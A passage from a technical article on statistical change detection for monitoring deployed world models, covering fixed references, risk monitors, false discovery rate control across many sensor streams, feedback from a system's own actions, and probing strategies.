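Regular retraining has the same effect, as with the model that recalibrated its own forecasts in the wind. Suppose engineers refit the model every 200 steps to the latest 200 readings and restart the monitor each time. The mean is then between 0.1 and 0.3 away from the newest model's prediction. Even an ideal monitor accumulates only about 4.4 nats of evidence before the next restart, less than half of the 9.2 it needs. If it keeps its evidence across refits, it reaches 9.2 after about 420 steps. But if the engineers refit after every few readings, the errors become too small for even this monitor to detect the drift.

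The remedy is again a frozen copy of the proof's model, or a data set from the time of the proof, which engineers replace only together with the proof. Such a fixed reference has costs of its own:

- It contains sampling error, which never averages out. The mean of 1,000 reference readings is typically off by about 0.03. A monitor sensitive enough to detect shifts of that size would treat the error as a change after about 18,000 steps, or half an hour at ten readings a second. The engineer has to allow for it with an interval around the estimate.
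- Harmless changes, such as the seasons, eventually cause alarms too, because the monitor never learns to regard them as normal.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for models that keep learning. The monitor compares the average expected loss of the successive updated models with the original model's loss on the original data. This reference stays fixed, so updates to the model can't lower the standard.

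### Changes of unknown form

A monitor can average over several bets, as with winds of unknown strength. Averaging ten bets, for shifts of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in both directions, loses at most log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of evidence compared with using only the right one. A learned bet instead estimates the shift from the readings since its starting time. Under drift, this estimate lags and is on average about half the current mean. The lag reduces the evidence by a quarter, and random error removes about another three nats.

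The table gives approximate mean delays for a guaranteed run length of 10,000. All monitors except the first try every starting time.

| Monitor | Sudden shift of 0.5 | Drift of 0.001 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on single readings | 2,800 | 1,020 |
| CUSUM for a shift of 0.25, direction known | 98 | 400 |
| Average of ten bets | 92 | 430 |
| Learned bet | 95 | 460 |

All of these test for a change in the mean. If the noise doubles while the mean stays at zero, each of the ten bets loses money in the long run. The engineer can add bets on the noise or have the learned bet also estimate the standard deviation, though this adds another parameter to learn.

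Kernel statistics can detect a wider range of changes. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two readings are, for example exp(−(x − y)²/2). The monitor adds the average similarity among new readings to the average similarity among reference readings, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. With this kernel, the result is zero on average if both groups have the same distribution and positive on average if the distributions differ in any way, including in their noise.

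The drawback of this generality is that the monitor needs a block of new readings before it can compare anything, and a subtle change may need a large block. Computation also grows with the number of pairs compared. Wang and Xie note that the performance of such methods is much harder to analyse than that of likelihood ratios, and that there is no clear lower bound on the delay to compare them with. Engineers can still set the threshold by simulating the model. Kernel statistics also need a fixed reference, because a sliding reference absorbs drift regardless of which statistic is used.

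### Changes that end before the alarm

A change that lasts only L steps and shifts the mean by δ standard deviations yields about Lδ²/2 nats of evidence. A shift of one standard deviation for ten steps yields 5 nats, but an alarm at a threshold of log 10,000 requires 9.2. Even a CUSUM designed for exactly this shift detects it only about one time in ten. After the shift ends, the CUSUM's sum falls by 0.5 per step on average, so the evidence is gone within about ten steps.

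Window length matters most for changes like this. In a window of ten readings that coincides with the disturbance, the average is 3.2 standard errors from zero, while in a window of 640 it is only 0.4 away. A monitor can run several window lengths at once, for example doubling from 10 to 640 readings. Splitting the false-alarm limit among these seven windows raises the evidence needed for an alarm by about log 7 ≈ 2 nats, and the monitor will still miss a change that never produced enough evidence.

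Short disturbances that recur are easier to catch. If the mean shifts by 1 for ten steps in every hundred, it is 0.1 too high on average, and a CUSUM for a lasting shift of 0.1 detects this after about 1,840 steps. A threshold on single readings works well for one large shock, like the blow with the broomstick. A single reading five standard deviations from the prediction yields 12.5 nats for a bet on a shift of that size.

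### Testing only for harmful changes

Monitors for changes of any form also react to harmless ones. Ward and colleagues note that a new background colour could set off theirs. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid such alarms by testing only whether a loss has risen too far. The engineer chooses a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every prediction that misses by more than the proof allows, and a tolerance ε. The risk is the expected loss, and the hypothesis is that

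average risk over the first t steps ≤ reference risk + ε, for every t.

The monitor computes an upper confidence bound U for the reference risk from labelled data, and a confidence sequence with lower limits L for the average risk since deployment. It raises an alarm when L > U + ε. If U fails with probability at most δ₁ and the confidence sequence fails with probability at most δ₂, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. The confidence sequence requires independent observations, but their distributions can differ, so the guarantee holds under drift.

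In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and tolerated a rise of up to 10 percentage points in a network's error rate. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them was not consistently harmful, but moving them sideways was, even though that is arguably the mildest of the three distortions to a human eye.

On the windy line, let the loss be 1 for a slip and 0 for a success. The reference risk is 0.25, and a tolerance of 0.10 puts the limit at 0.35. The wind lowers the risk to 0.05 for an agent moving right, so this monitor correctly raises no alarm if the proof needs only an upper limit on slips. The wind raises the risk to 0.45 for an agent moving left. But if the wind starts after 1,000 calm left moves, the average risk doesn't pass 0.35 until the agent has made another 1,000 left moves in the wind. Until then the hypothesis is still true, and an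 alarm would count as false.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, therefore test whether the risk stays below the limit at every single step. Their gambler's wealth is multiplied at each step by

1 + λ · (loss − limit),

where the gambler sets λ ≥ 0 from past data, small enough to keep the wealth nonnegative. This bet is fair whenever the expected loss is at most the limit. For the agent moving left in the wind, the best λ is about 0.44, which gives the same payoffs as the projection bet and so the same growth of 0.021 nats per move. If a new gambler enters at every step, a run length of 10,000 costs a delay of about 430 moves, less than half the time the average risk takes to cross the limit. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats a harmful rise as a change that can start at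 any time, and its expected delay depends inversely on the size of the rise.

If a proof requires the limit to hold at every step, it needs the test of every step, as in the comparison of forecasts, because the average can stay low even when a few steps exceed the limit.

### Few labels, or none

These tests can be run only if the loss can be computed. For a world model that predicts the next sensor reading, that is possible one step later, when the reading arrives. But if the loss depends on something the robot can't measure, such as its true distance from a person, someone has to supply the label.

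In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to estimate which inputs will cause large errors. Suppose that 10% of cases in the labelled reference data have large errors, and that the estimator wrongly flags 3% of all cases. If it flags 25% of cases after deployment, at least 22% should have large errors, up from 10%. This calculation assumes that wrong flags haven't become more common, which nobody can check without labels. In fog, for example, the estimator may flag many unfamiliar images that the main model still handles well.

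The estimator doesn't have to be accurate. In tests on four data sets with artificial shifts, estimators that explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors detected 83% of harmful shifts, with a false discovery rate of 11%. On census data with natural differences between states and years, the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, although false discoveries fell to about 2%. Schirmer and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty instead of a second model, and relax the assumption so that wrong flags may become more common as long as the flags miss at least as many large errors.

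A small number of true labels removes the need for this assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label most of the data and use the true labels to correct its bias:

estimated risk = average loss with machine labels on unlabelled data + average of (true loss − loss with machine labels) on labelled data.

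The estimate is right on average however bad the machine labels are. Bad labels only make it noisier, which delays the alarm.

They tested the method on an image classifier with gradually increasing noise, using one image with a true label and 15 unlabelled images per step. The average risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised it at about step 800, so the machine labels cut the delay by about a fifth. The monitor of Schirmer and colleagues, which uses no labels, did not raise the alarm during the experiment. These delays are for a lenient total false-alarm limit of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen them.

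## Monitoring many variables at once

A world model usually predicts many quantities at each step, and any of them can stop fitting the model while the others still fit. Take 1,000 copies of the line, each with an agent that always moves right and a monitor whose false-alarm probability is exactly 0.05. If the monitors are independent, about 50 of them will raise a false alarm, and the chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁻²³. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) simulated 100 streams without any change, each with its own Shiryaev–Roberts detector whose false-alarm probability was at most 0.05 over 400 steps. At least one detector raised a false alarm in 97% of the runs.

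The simplest correction divides the false-alarm limit by the number of monitors. With 1,000 lines, each monitor gets 0.05/1,000 and raises the alarm at a wealth of 20,000 instead of 20. The overall false-alarm probability is then at most 0.05, no matter how the lines depend on one another. In the strong wind, this adds log(1000)/0.144, or about 48 steps, to the delay, which rises from 21 to 69.

Whether this is the best rule depends on what the engineer wants to know. Knowing that something has changed may be enough to stop a robot, but repairing it requires knowing which variables changed, which takes more evidence.

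### Has anything changed?

One way to combine the evidence is to average the wealth of the 1,000 gamblers and raise the alarm when the average reaches 20. The average is a valid e-value however the lines depend on each other, just as a mixture of bets on a single line is. The alarm never comes later than with separate monitors, because a single gambler with 20,000 is enough to bring the average to 20.

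If an alarm can come at any time, each bet must be fair given the past of all the streams. In an example by Dandapanthula and Ramdas, one stream shows at each step what another will show at the next. A monitor that reads both could stop just before a loss, and the wealth at that moment would no longer be valid evidence.

Multiplying the wealths uses the evidence more fully but requires a further condition. For two e-values, Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, require that the second average at most 1 given the first, under the hypothesis. Independent e-values meet this condition, and *E-values* (2019) proves that when they are all at least 1, no other valid way of combining them gives a larger result.

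If the lines are dependent, the product can raise false alarms far too often. For example, when all 1,000 readings come from the same sensor, a single success multiplies the product by 1.267¹⁰⁰⁰, so three quarters of all calm runs end in a false alarm at the first step.

Even when the lines are independent, the plain product is poor at detecting changes that affect only some of them. If the wind blows on 100 lines, those lines gain 0.144 nats each per step, while the other 900 lose 0.225 each, so the total falls by about 188 nats per step. The total can grow only if the wind blows on more than 61% of the lines. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, describe the same problem in a detector that adds the log likelihood ratios of all sensors.

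They solve it by assuming that only a fraction p₀ of the streams will change. In the language of betting, each gambler keeps 1 − p₀ in their pocket and bets only p₀. The monitor then multiplies the terms

1 − p₀ + p₀ · W

for all lines, where W is the wealth of a gambler who bets everything. An unchanged line now costs at most −log(1 − p₀) in total, however long the run. The next table gives approximate delays at α = 0.05 if the strong wind blows from the start on one line or on 100.

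| Rule for 1,000 lines | Valid under any dependence | 1 line changed | 100 lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors, threshold 20,000 | yes | 69 steps | 42 |
| Average wealth | yes | 69 | 28 |
| Product with p₀ = 0.001 | no | 76 | 18 |
| Product with p₀ = 0.1 | no | 770 | 3 |
| Plain product | no | never | never |

The best p₀ depends on how many lines will change, which nobody knows in advance, so the monitor can average the products for p₀ = 0.001 and p₀ = 0.1. This loses at most log 2 nats compared with the better of the two, which delays detection by about five steps if one line changes and by less than one step if 100 do.

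If the wind rises later, the monitor can instead average the lines' Shiryaev–Roberts statistics. The average has the same run-length guarantee, again under any dependence between the lines. None of these rules can detect a change that affects only the dependence between the variables.

### Sparse and widespread changes

Xie and Siegmund's own detector uses each stream's generalized likelihood ratio in place of W and doesn't require the size of the change to be known in advance. They compared it with several alternatives on 100 independent streams of normally distributed data. Every detector had an average run length of about 5,000. The table gives mean delays for a shift of one standard deviation.

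| Streams changed | Largest single statistic | Mixture with p₀ = 0.1 | All streams assumed changed (p₀ = 1) | Sum of separate CUSUMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The largest single statistic is best when only one stream changes, because it leaves out the noise in the other 99. But it is the slowest once ten have changed, because it doesn't combine their evidence. The mixture is never far from the best. The sum of CUSUMs also suits streams that change at different times, because each CUSUM estimates its own starting time, but this experiment doesn't show that advantage.

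Estimating many shifts at once requires a lot of evidence. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound on the worst-case evidence that a detector must collect when K streams have unknown shifts. The bound contains the terms log γ and (K/2) · log log γ, where γ is the run length. For 1,000 streams and a run length of 10,000, the first term is 9 nats and the second is about 1,100. The bound holds only in the limit of long run lengths, so these numbers are not a forecast, but they illustrate why a detector has to assume something about the change, such as that it affects few streams.

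A robot may also lack the bandwidth to read every sensor at each step. One rule in Halme and Koivunen's survey is to monitor a single stream until its CUSUM returns to zero, then switch to the next. This takes 4.9 steps on average on a calm line, so one round of 1,000 lines takes about 4,900 steps. Wind on a single line may blow for most of that time before the monitor checks that line. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) studies the same constraint.

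### Which variables changed?

A monitor that flags individual variables may flag some that have not changed. An engineer monitoring 1,000 variables may accept a few false alarms among many correct ones. The false discovery rate (FDR), which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995, is the expected fraction of alarms that are false, counting the fraction as zero if there are no alarms.

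Wang and Ramdas adapted Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to e-values. Their version, e-BH, limits the FDR to α for K streams as follows:

1. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. It compares the kth largest with K/(αk).
3. It finds the largest k for which the e-value reaches this threshold, and raises an alarm for the top k streams.

Suppose ten sensors have the e-values 90, 60, 40, 26, 9, 3, 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α = 0.1.

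| Rank k | e-value | Threshold 100/k | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | no |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | yes |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | yes |
| 4 | 26 | 25 | yes |
| 5 | 9 | 20 | no |
| 6 | 3 | 16.7 | no |

The last four sensors also miss their thresholds, so 4 is the largest rank that meets its threshold. The e-BH procedure therefore flags the first four sensors, including the first, which missed its own threshold. Separate monitors would each need a wealth of 100, so none would raise an alarm.

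If e-BH names R streams, each has an e-value of at least K/(αR), so its share of the list, 1/R, is at most α/K times its e-value. The fraction of named streams that are unchanged is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all unchanged streams. There are at most K such e-values, each with a mean of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α. This proof does not require independence, although *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026), which applies e-BH to parallel streams, states the guarantee only for independent ones.

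e-BH is not the best possible rule. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) presents a version that names every stream e-BH names, and sometimes more, under the same guarantee. It accepts a list if every group of streams has an average e-value of at least 1/α times the fraction of the list that lies in the group. One of these groups consists of all unchanged streams, and its average e-value has a mean of at most 1, which limits the FDR to α. In the example, the improved rule also names the fifth sensor. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) does the same for the original procedure, which uses p-values and needs independence or a form of positive dependence.

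### Tests that arrive over time

e-BH needs all the e-values at once. Suppose instead that a company takes its robot to a new site every week and tests the model there. It has to decide about each site before it knows the results from later ones.

Online procedures treat α as a budget to spend over an unlimited sequence of tests. The engineer chooses shares g₁, g₂, … that add up to at most 1. The procedure e-LOND raises an alarm at test t if the e-value reaches

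1 / (α · g_t · (R + 1)),

where R is the number of earlier alarms. With α = 0.05 and g_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), the tenth site needs an e-value of 2,200 if there has been no alarm so far, but only 440 after four alarms. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) proves that the FDR is at most α after every test. The proof is like the one for e-BH, because an alarm's share of the list is at most 1/(R + 1) and shrinks as the list grows.

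Alpha-investing works with p-values. It starts with a small wealth, spends some of it on each test, and earns some back with each alarm. LORD++, a method of this kind, tests at the level

w₀ · g_t + (α − w₀) · g_(t−τ₁) + α · (g_(t−τ₂) + g_(t−τ₃) + …),

where w₀ is the starting wealth and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the numbers of the tests that raised earlier alarms. With the settings in *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (2025) and α = 0.05, the 20th test has a level of only 0.00001 if there has been no alarm before. If it still raises one, the level of the next test jumps to 0.0023.

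These jumps make the method sensitive, but *Online FDR Controlling procedures for statistical SIS Model* (2026) describes two drawbacks. In "alpha-death", a long run without alarms uses up the budget, so later faults go unnoticed. In "piggybacking", a series of correct alarms raises the next test levels so much that false alarms become easy. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) notes that the FDR guarantee also requires the p-values from unchanged sites to be independent of all the others. Robots that share software or weather may violate this condition, but e-LOND doesn't need it. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) extends the closure idea to online procedures.

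### The conflict with a finite run length

A monitor with a finite average run length can't keep the FDR below 1 under every stopping rule. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove this from the fact that a finite run length makes a false alarm certain eventually. If nothing ever changes, an operator who stops at the first alarm has only false detections, however long the average run length is.

Limiting the FDR at each fixed time doesn't limit it when an operator stops at the first alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested a fixed-time method by Axel Gandy and Din-Houn Lau on 100 unchanged streams. At steps 100, 200 and 400, about 5% of the runs showed a false alarm, as intended. But 91% of the runs had a false alarm at some point in the first 400 steps.

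They therefore limit the "error over patience" instead, which is the FDR at the moment of stopping divided by the expected number of steps until then, for the worst stopping rule and the worst times of change. If this ratio is at most α, the average run length is at least 1/α, and an operator who stops within B steps on average has an FDR of at most αB.

To meet this limit, they apply e-BH to the Shiryaev–Roberts statistics of the streams. For 1,000 lines, a mission of 10,000 steps and an FDR of 0.05, α is 0.05/10,000. The first line on the list needs a statistic of 2 × 10⁸, which takes about 133 steps to reach in the strong wind, compared with 85 for a line monitored alone. If 100 lines are already on the list, the next one needs about 101 steps.

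In another of their simulations, 10 or 50 of 100 streams shifted by half a standard deviation. The table gives the mean number of steps until the list contained 80% of the changed streams. Both methods had an error limit of 0.05 over 400 steps, and each raised a false alarm in 3% of the runs without a change.

| Method | 10 streams changed | 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|
| e-BH on Shiryaev–Roberts statistics | 85 | 77 |
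| Same high threshold for every stream | 104 | 112 |

Identifying which streams have changed takes longer than detecting that at least one has. When 25 of 50 streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, the sum of CUSUMs raised an alarm after 8 steps on average and the e-BH method after 27, although both had a run length of about 1,000. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also prove that, for independent streams, identifying a changed stream requires enough evidence from that stream itself, no matter how clearly the others have changed.

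Keeping an ordinary FDR limit at every stopping time means giving up the finite run length. Late changes then take longer to detect, as under a lifetime limit on false alarms. A Bayesian detector avoids this delay only if its prior is right. In the same study, one Bayesian detector had an FDR of 4% at its first alarm when the changes followed its prior, but 92% when 50 streams all changed at step 251.

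### Groups, weights and the number of alarms

Faults often affect related variables, such as all the sensors on one cable. The engineer can divide 1,000 variables into 20 groups of 50, average the e-values within each group, and test the 20 averages. With separate limits for the groups, a single changed variable still needs a wealth of 50 × 20/0.05 = 20,000, the same as without grouping. If the strong wind hits all 50 lines of a group, the alarm comes after about 31 steps instead of 42, but the engineer learns only which group changed.

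Weights can help the monitor detect changes faster in the variables that the safety proof needs most. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that e-BH needs only the means of the unchanged streams' e-values to add up to at most K. The engineer can therefore multiply the e-values by weights that add up to K. Suppose ten variables matter to the proof and together get half the total weight, or 50 each. The monitor then takes about 42 steps instead of 69 to detect a change in one of them alone, while the delay for the other 990 variables rises only to about 73.

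Controlling the FDR is risky if some false alarms are much worse than others. Once e-BH has flagged 99 harmless changes among 1,000 variables, its threshold for a variable that the proof relies on falls from 20,000 to 200. A false alarm about that variable could stop the robot, even though only one of the 100 flagged variables would be wrong. It is safer to test the ten critical variables separately, with their own limit on the probability of any false alarm. Dividing half of α equally among them gives each a threshold of 10/0.025 = 400, the same as with the weights, and harmless changes in other variables can't lower it.

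The total number of alarms also matters, because operators who see too many false ones may start to ignore all alarms. If each of 1,000 monitors has a run length of 1,000,000 steps, a false alarm comes about every 1,000 steps, or every 100 seconds at ten observations a second. With one real change in 100,000 steps, 99% of the alarms are false. Reducing that share to about 10% requires a run length of 900 million steps for each monitor, which adds about 47 steps to the delay in the strong wind. A single broken cable can still set off 50 correct alarms at once. Limiting false alarms doesn't prevent this, so the system should report them as one event.

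## Testing on data that the system's own actions produce

A robot's actions determine which data its monitor receives. If an agent on the line turns round after a thousand moves to the right, the stream of positions changes even though the wind doesn't. The policy (the rule the system uses to choose actions) may also change during the run, because the system is still learning or because it responds to the monitor.

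### Why the false-alarm limit survives

Let h be the recorded history and a the next action, which the policy chooses with probability π(a | h). The model gives a probability p(x | h, a) for each next state x. The gambler places a bet e(x) after seeing the action but before seeing the outcome, and the bet is fair for that action, so Σ p(x | h, a) · e(x) ≤ 1. Averaged over actions and outcomes, the payoff is

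Σ_a π(a | h) · Σ_x p(x | h, a) · e(x) ≤ Σ_a π(a | h) = 1.

The gambler's wealth therefore can't grow on average under any policy, and Ville's inequality gives the usual limit. The policy may change at every step or learn from its mistakes. It may also slow the robot down whenever the wealth passes 10, because the wealth depends only on the recorded history. In a likelihood ratio, the policy's term π(a | h) cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

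The robust models of Kurečka and colleagues fit this argument because they restrict only the next state given the history and the latest action. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides, 2023) proves the corresponding result for the average run length, which is at least γ for a CUSUM with threshold log γ under every policy that chooses its actions from past data.

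The test does have to take the action into account, or a balance of left and right moves can hide the wind.

### A cause missing from the record

The proof assumes that x has probability p(x | h, a) when this particular policy has chosen a. This assumption can fail if the policy reacts to something unrecorded that also affects the outcome.

Suppose that at every step a gust blows left or right with equal probability, independently of the past. A move with the gust succeeds with probability 0.95, and a move against it with probability 0.55. An agent that can't feel the gust succeeds 75% of the time in both directions, as the model predicts. Now the agent gets a wind sensor, whose readings don't go into the log, and always moves with the gust. Its success rate rises to 95%, and a gambler who bets on that rate reaches a wealth of 20 after about 21 moves, even though the line hasn't changed since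 the engineer measured it.

This alarm is correct in that the logged moves no longer follow the model's probabilities, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude that the line has changed. The same mechanism can hide a real fault. If worn wheels lower every success probability by 0.2, the agent with the sensor succeeds 75% of the time and its log fits the model. Without the sensor, it would succeed only 55% of the time.

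One remedy is to log everything the policy uses, though the model must then also give probabilities for each sensor reading. Another is to have the agent ignore its sensor on a random tenth of the steps and choose its direction by coin toss. Bets placed only on those steps are fair again, but a test that needs 21 moves takes about 210 steps. People can also be unrecorded causes, for example an operator who takes over whenever the floor looks icy.

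Deleting data can do similar damage. If engineers discard every trip that contains a slip, only successes remain. A fair bet that pays 1/0.75 for a success then reaches a wealth of 20 after 11 moves, even though nothing on the line has changed.

### Policy updates and exchangeability

Conformal martingales lose their guarantee when the policy changes. The delivery robot slips at 2% of its dry crossings and 18% of its wet ones. It uses only dry routes for months, until a software update sends it along wet ones. A gambler who knows both rates and starts betting on the ranks of the slips at the update reaches a wealth of 20 after about 12 crossings, even though the floors are no more slippery than before. The update does not affect a test of the slip probability given the type of crossing.

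Systems that learn after deployment go through many small updates of this kind. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a conformal martingale on the same errors that such a system learns from. Three frozen forecasters predicted the next 96 values of a series. A small filter rescaled and shifted their forecasts, and it adjusted these corrections after each new error. The monitor ranked each error among the latest 250 and raised an alarm at the usual threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit.

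The data were five public series, including weather, traffic and electricity use. With no faults added, the monitor raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs. This monitor had no exact guarantee, because it forgot old errors and restarted after each alarm. But the textbook version, which does neither, also reached the threshold in all 180 runs. If the errors had been exchangeable, the expected number of runs reaching it would have been at most 9.

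Real series can change by themselves, so some of these alarms may have been justified. Han and colleagues therefore also simulated data in which nothing changed. Two forecasts issued one step apart share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so a single noisy value can increase 96 consecutive errors. To isolate this effect, they ran the textbook martingale both with overlapping outcomes and with fresh outcomes for each forecast, using 60 runs of 20,000 steps. The ranges come from three repetitions with different random tie-breaks.

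| Filter | Outcomes | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the true values | fresh | 2–3 of 60 |
| Fixed at the true values | overlapping | 58–59 of 60 |
| Learning | fresh | 1–2 of 60 |
| Learning | overlapping | 54–55 of 60 |

Here the overlap causes the false alarms, and learning adds none. In another simulation, learning caused them. The filter started with a poor estimate of the noise, and as the estimate improved, the average error score rose from 90.2 to 96.1. The monitor flagged this rise as a change and raised false alarms in all 60 runs. With the noise estimate held fixed, only 1 to 3 of 60 runs had a false alarm, and there were none when the warm-up period before monitoring was longer.

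The paper's title identifies the exchangeability assumption as the problem, and the paper's results support that explanation more strongly than they support adaptation as the cause. On the real series, the textbook martingale also raised an alarm on the frozen forecasters' errors in all 45 runs, or in 39 of 45 when those errors were scaled by recent noise, as the filter's were. Using only every 96th score reduced the share of real-data sequences that crossed the alarm threshold from about two thirds to about 4%, although no theorem covers a learning filter on such data.

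Each alarm also partly reset the filter. After a brief disturbance in the weather series, these resets made the errors grow out of control for two of the three forecasters. The study covers only one kind of filter, but it shows that a nominal 5% limit can be useless if nobody has checked the scores for dependence.

### Feedback that hides a fault

A valid monitor can still fail to detect a change. In the same study, Han and colleagues added a lasting change to the data and ran an e-detector on the forecasting errors. Within 960 steps, it raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen forecasters' errors, but in none of the 45 runs on the learning filter's errors. The filter had adapted to the change within 96 steps. With realistic feedback delays, the filter still forecast worse than the frozen forecasters in 29 of 30 comparisons.

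A controller can hide a physical fault in the same way. For example, suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C while it is 0 °C outside. In the model, the room loses 1% of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature every minute, and the heater adds 0.1 °C per minute for each kilowatt, so holding 20 °C takes 2 kW. Random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C.

Then someone leaves a window ajar, and the loss rises to 1.25% per minute. At first the temperature falls 0.05 °C short of its target, but the controller removes a tenth of the remaining shortfall each minute and ends up at 2.5 kW. A monitor of the temperature alone has only the brief dip to work with. In units of the noise, the shortfall after k minutes is 0.5 · 0.9ᵏ, so the total evidence is about

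Σ (0.5 · 0.9ᵏ)²/2 ≈ 0.7 nats,

far below the 3.0 needed for an alarm at α = 0.05. The temperature then looks normal for as long as the heater can keep up.

A monitor that also reads the heater's power detects the fault easily. At 2.5 kW the model predicts 20.05 °C for the next minute, but the actual temperature averages 20.00 °C. This gap of half a standard deviation adds an average of 0.125 nats of evidence per minute, so the alarm comes after about 24 minutes. The controller hides the fault from a temperature-only monitor by changing the power, but a test of the next state given the action can still detect it.

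The fault matters even while the room is warm. The model implies that a 3 kW heater can keep the room at 20 °C when it is as cold as −10 °C outside, but with the window ajar the heater can do so only down to −4 °C.

### Policies that avoid the evidence

Whatever test the monitor uses, evidence against the world model builds up slowly if the policy rarely visits the states where the KL divergence between the true and predicted outcomes of an action is large.

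Suppose good tyres skid in 1% of fast corners and worn tyres in 10%, while slow corners are safe with both. Each fast corner on worn tyres provides about 0.144 nats of evidence, so 21 of them are enough for an alarm. Many vehicles have a safety filter that overrides actions it classifies as risky. If the filter lets the car take only one corner in 50 fast, detection takes more than 1,000 corners. The system then discovers the worn tyres in an emergency, when the car has to swerve at speed. Training can make this worse, because a policy that loses reward for every alarm can learn to avoid fast corners even where they are safe.

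*Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, by Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), measures the effect in a simulated warehouse with room for five items. A learned policy orders stock to maximise profit, and a CUSUM on the daily profit tests for changes in demand. When demand is low, the profitable policy keeps little stock. If demand then rises, the stock sells out during the day, and the records don't show how many more customers would have bought something. The table compares this policy with one that refills the warehouse every day. Both had false-alarm rates of about 1% or lower.

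| Average daily demand | Delay under the profitable policy | Delay with full stock |
|---|---|---|
| from 2 to 4 | 175 days | 19 days |
| from 2 to 3 | 344 | 63 |
| from 4 to 1.8 | 228 | 96 |

The size of the gap depends on how the detector is tuned. With a smaller tolerance for changes in profit, the delays in the first row were 100 and 20 days.

### Probing

Refilling the warehouse is an example of a probe, an action chosen because the model and its rivals predict different results for it. Statisticians call this controlled sensing, and control engineers call it active fault detection. If each outcome depends only on the latest action, the shortest possible delay for a run length of γ is about

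log γ / max D(a),

where the maximum is over all actions. Veeravalli and colleagues prove this bound and give a method that attains it for long run lengths, without knowing in advance which of a finite list of rivals is true. The method estimates the rival from a window of recent observations and takes the action that best separates this rival from the model. Now and then it takes a random action, because the best action for a wrong rival may never reveal the mistake. Random actions in a fixed share ε of steps would lengthen the delay by a factor of about 1/(1 − ε), so the method makes them rarer as the run length grows.

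*Learning Where to Look*, by Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), covers monitors that can read only one of several data streams at a time. It uses a rule from bandit problems (choosing among options with unknown payoffs) that favours promising or rarely tried streams. When the distributions before and after the change are known, this rule gives the shortest detection delay to first order.

In a Markov decision process, an action also affects which states come next. In *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, Banerjee, Liu and How (2016) choose the probe with the largest divergence for the next observation. This rule ignores later observations, but a robot may have to cross several uninformative cells to reach one where the rival models differ. Planning with D(s, a) as the reward would account for the steps needed to get there.

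The main proposal is to probe only when a change is suspected. The system follows its normal policy while the change statistic is low, switches to probes when the statistic passes a first threshold, and declares a change when the statistic passes a second. In a simulated warehouse with room for 20 items, the normal policy yielded 2.56 nats of information per step and the most informative policy yielded 8.45. The total cost was 4,980 when the system waited for the alarm under its normal policy and 4,579 when it probed on suspicion, a saving of 401. A controller that was told when demand changed had a total cost of 4,057. In one setting with room for only 10 items, the two policies yielded 1.17 and 1.72 nats per step, and probing saved 104. The thresholds minimise cost and don't enforce a separate limit on false alarms.

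In *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022) keep the normal policy until the alarm and let the alarm threshold depend on the current state. This makes better use of the evidence the policy produces, but it can't help if the policy produces none.

### How often to probe

Suppose the window is shut, but the heater's maximum output has dropped from 3 kW to 2.5 kW. The heater still works normally at its usual 2 kW, so normal operation yields no evidence of the drop. One minute at full power should warm the room by 0.10 °C, but the weakened heater warms it by only 0.05 °C. Each such probe yields 0.125 nats of evidence, and a CUSUM with a run length of 10,000 probes needs about 74 probes to detect the drop.

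Let f be the share of minutes used for probes, m the number of minutes between faults, c_P the cost of a probe, and c_D the cost of a minute with an undetected fault. The expected cost per fault is

f · m · c_P + c_D · log γ / (f · D),

which is lowest at f = √(c_D · log γ / (m · c_P · D)). If a fault occurs once in a million minutes (about two years) and the two costs are equal, the thermostat should probe about every two hours. Detection then takes six days.

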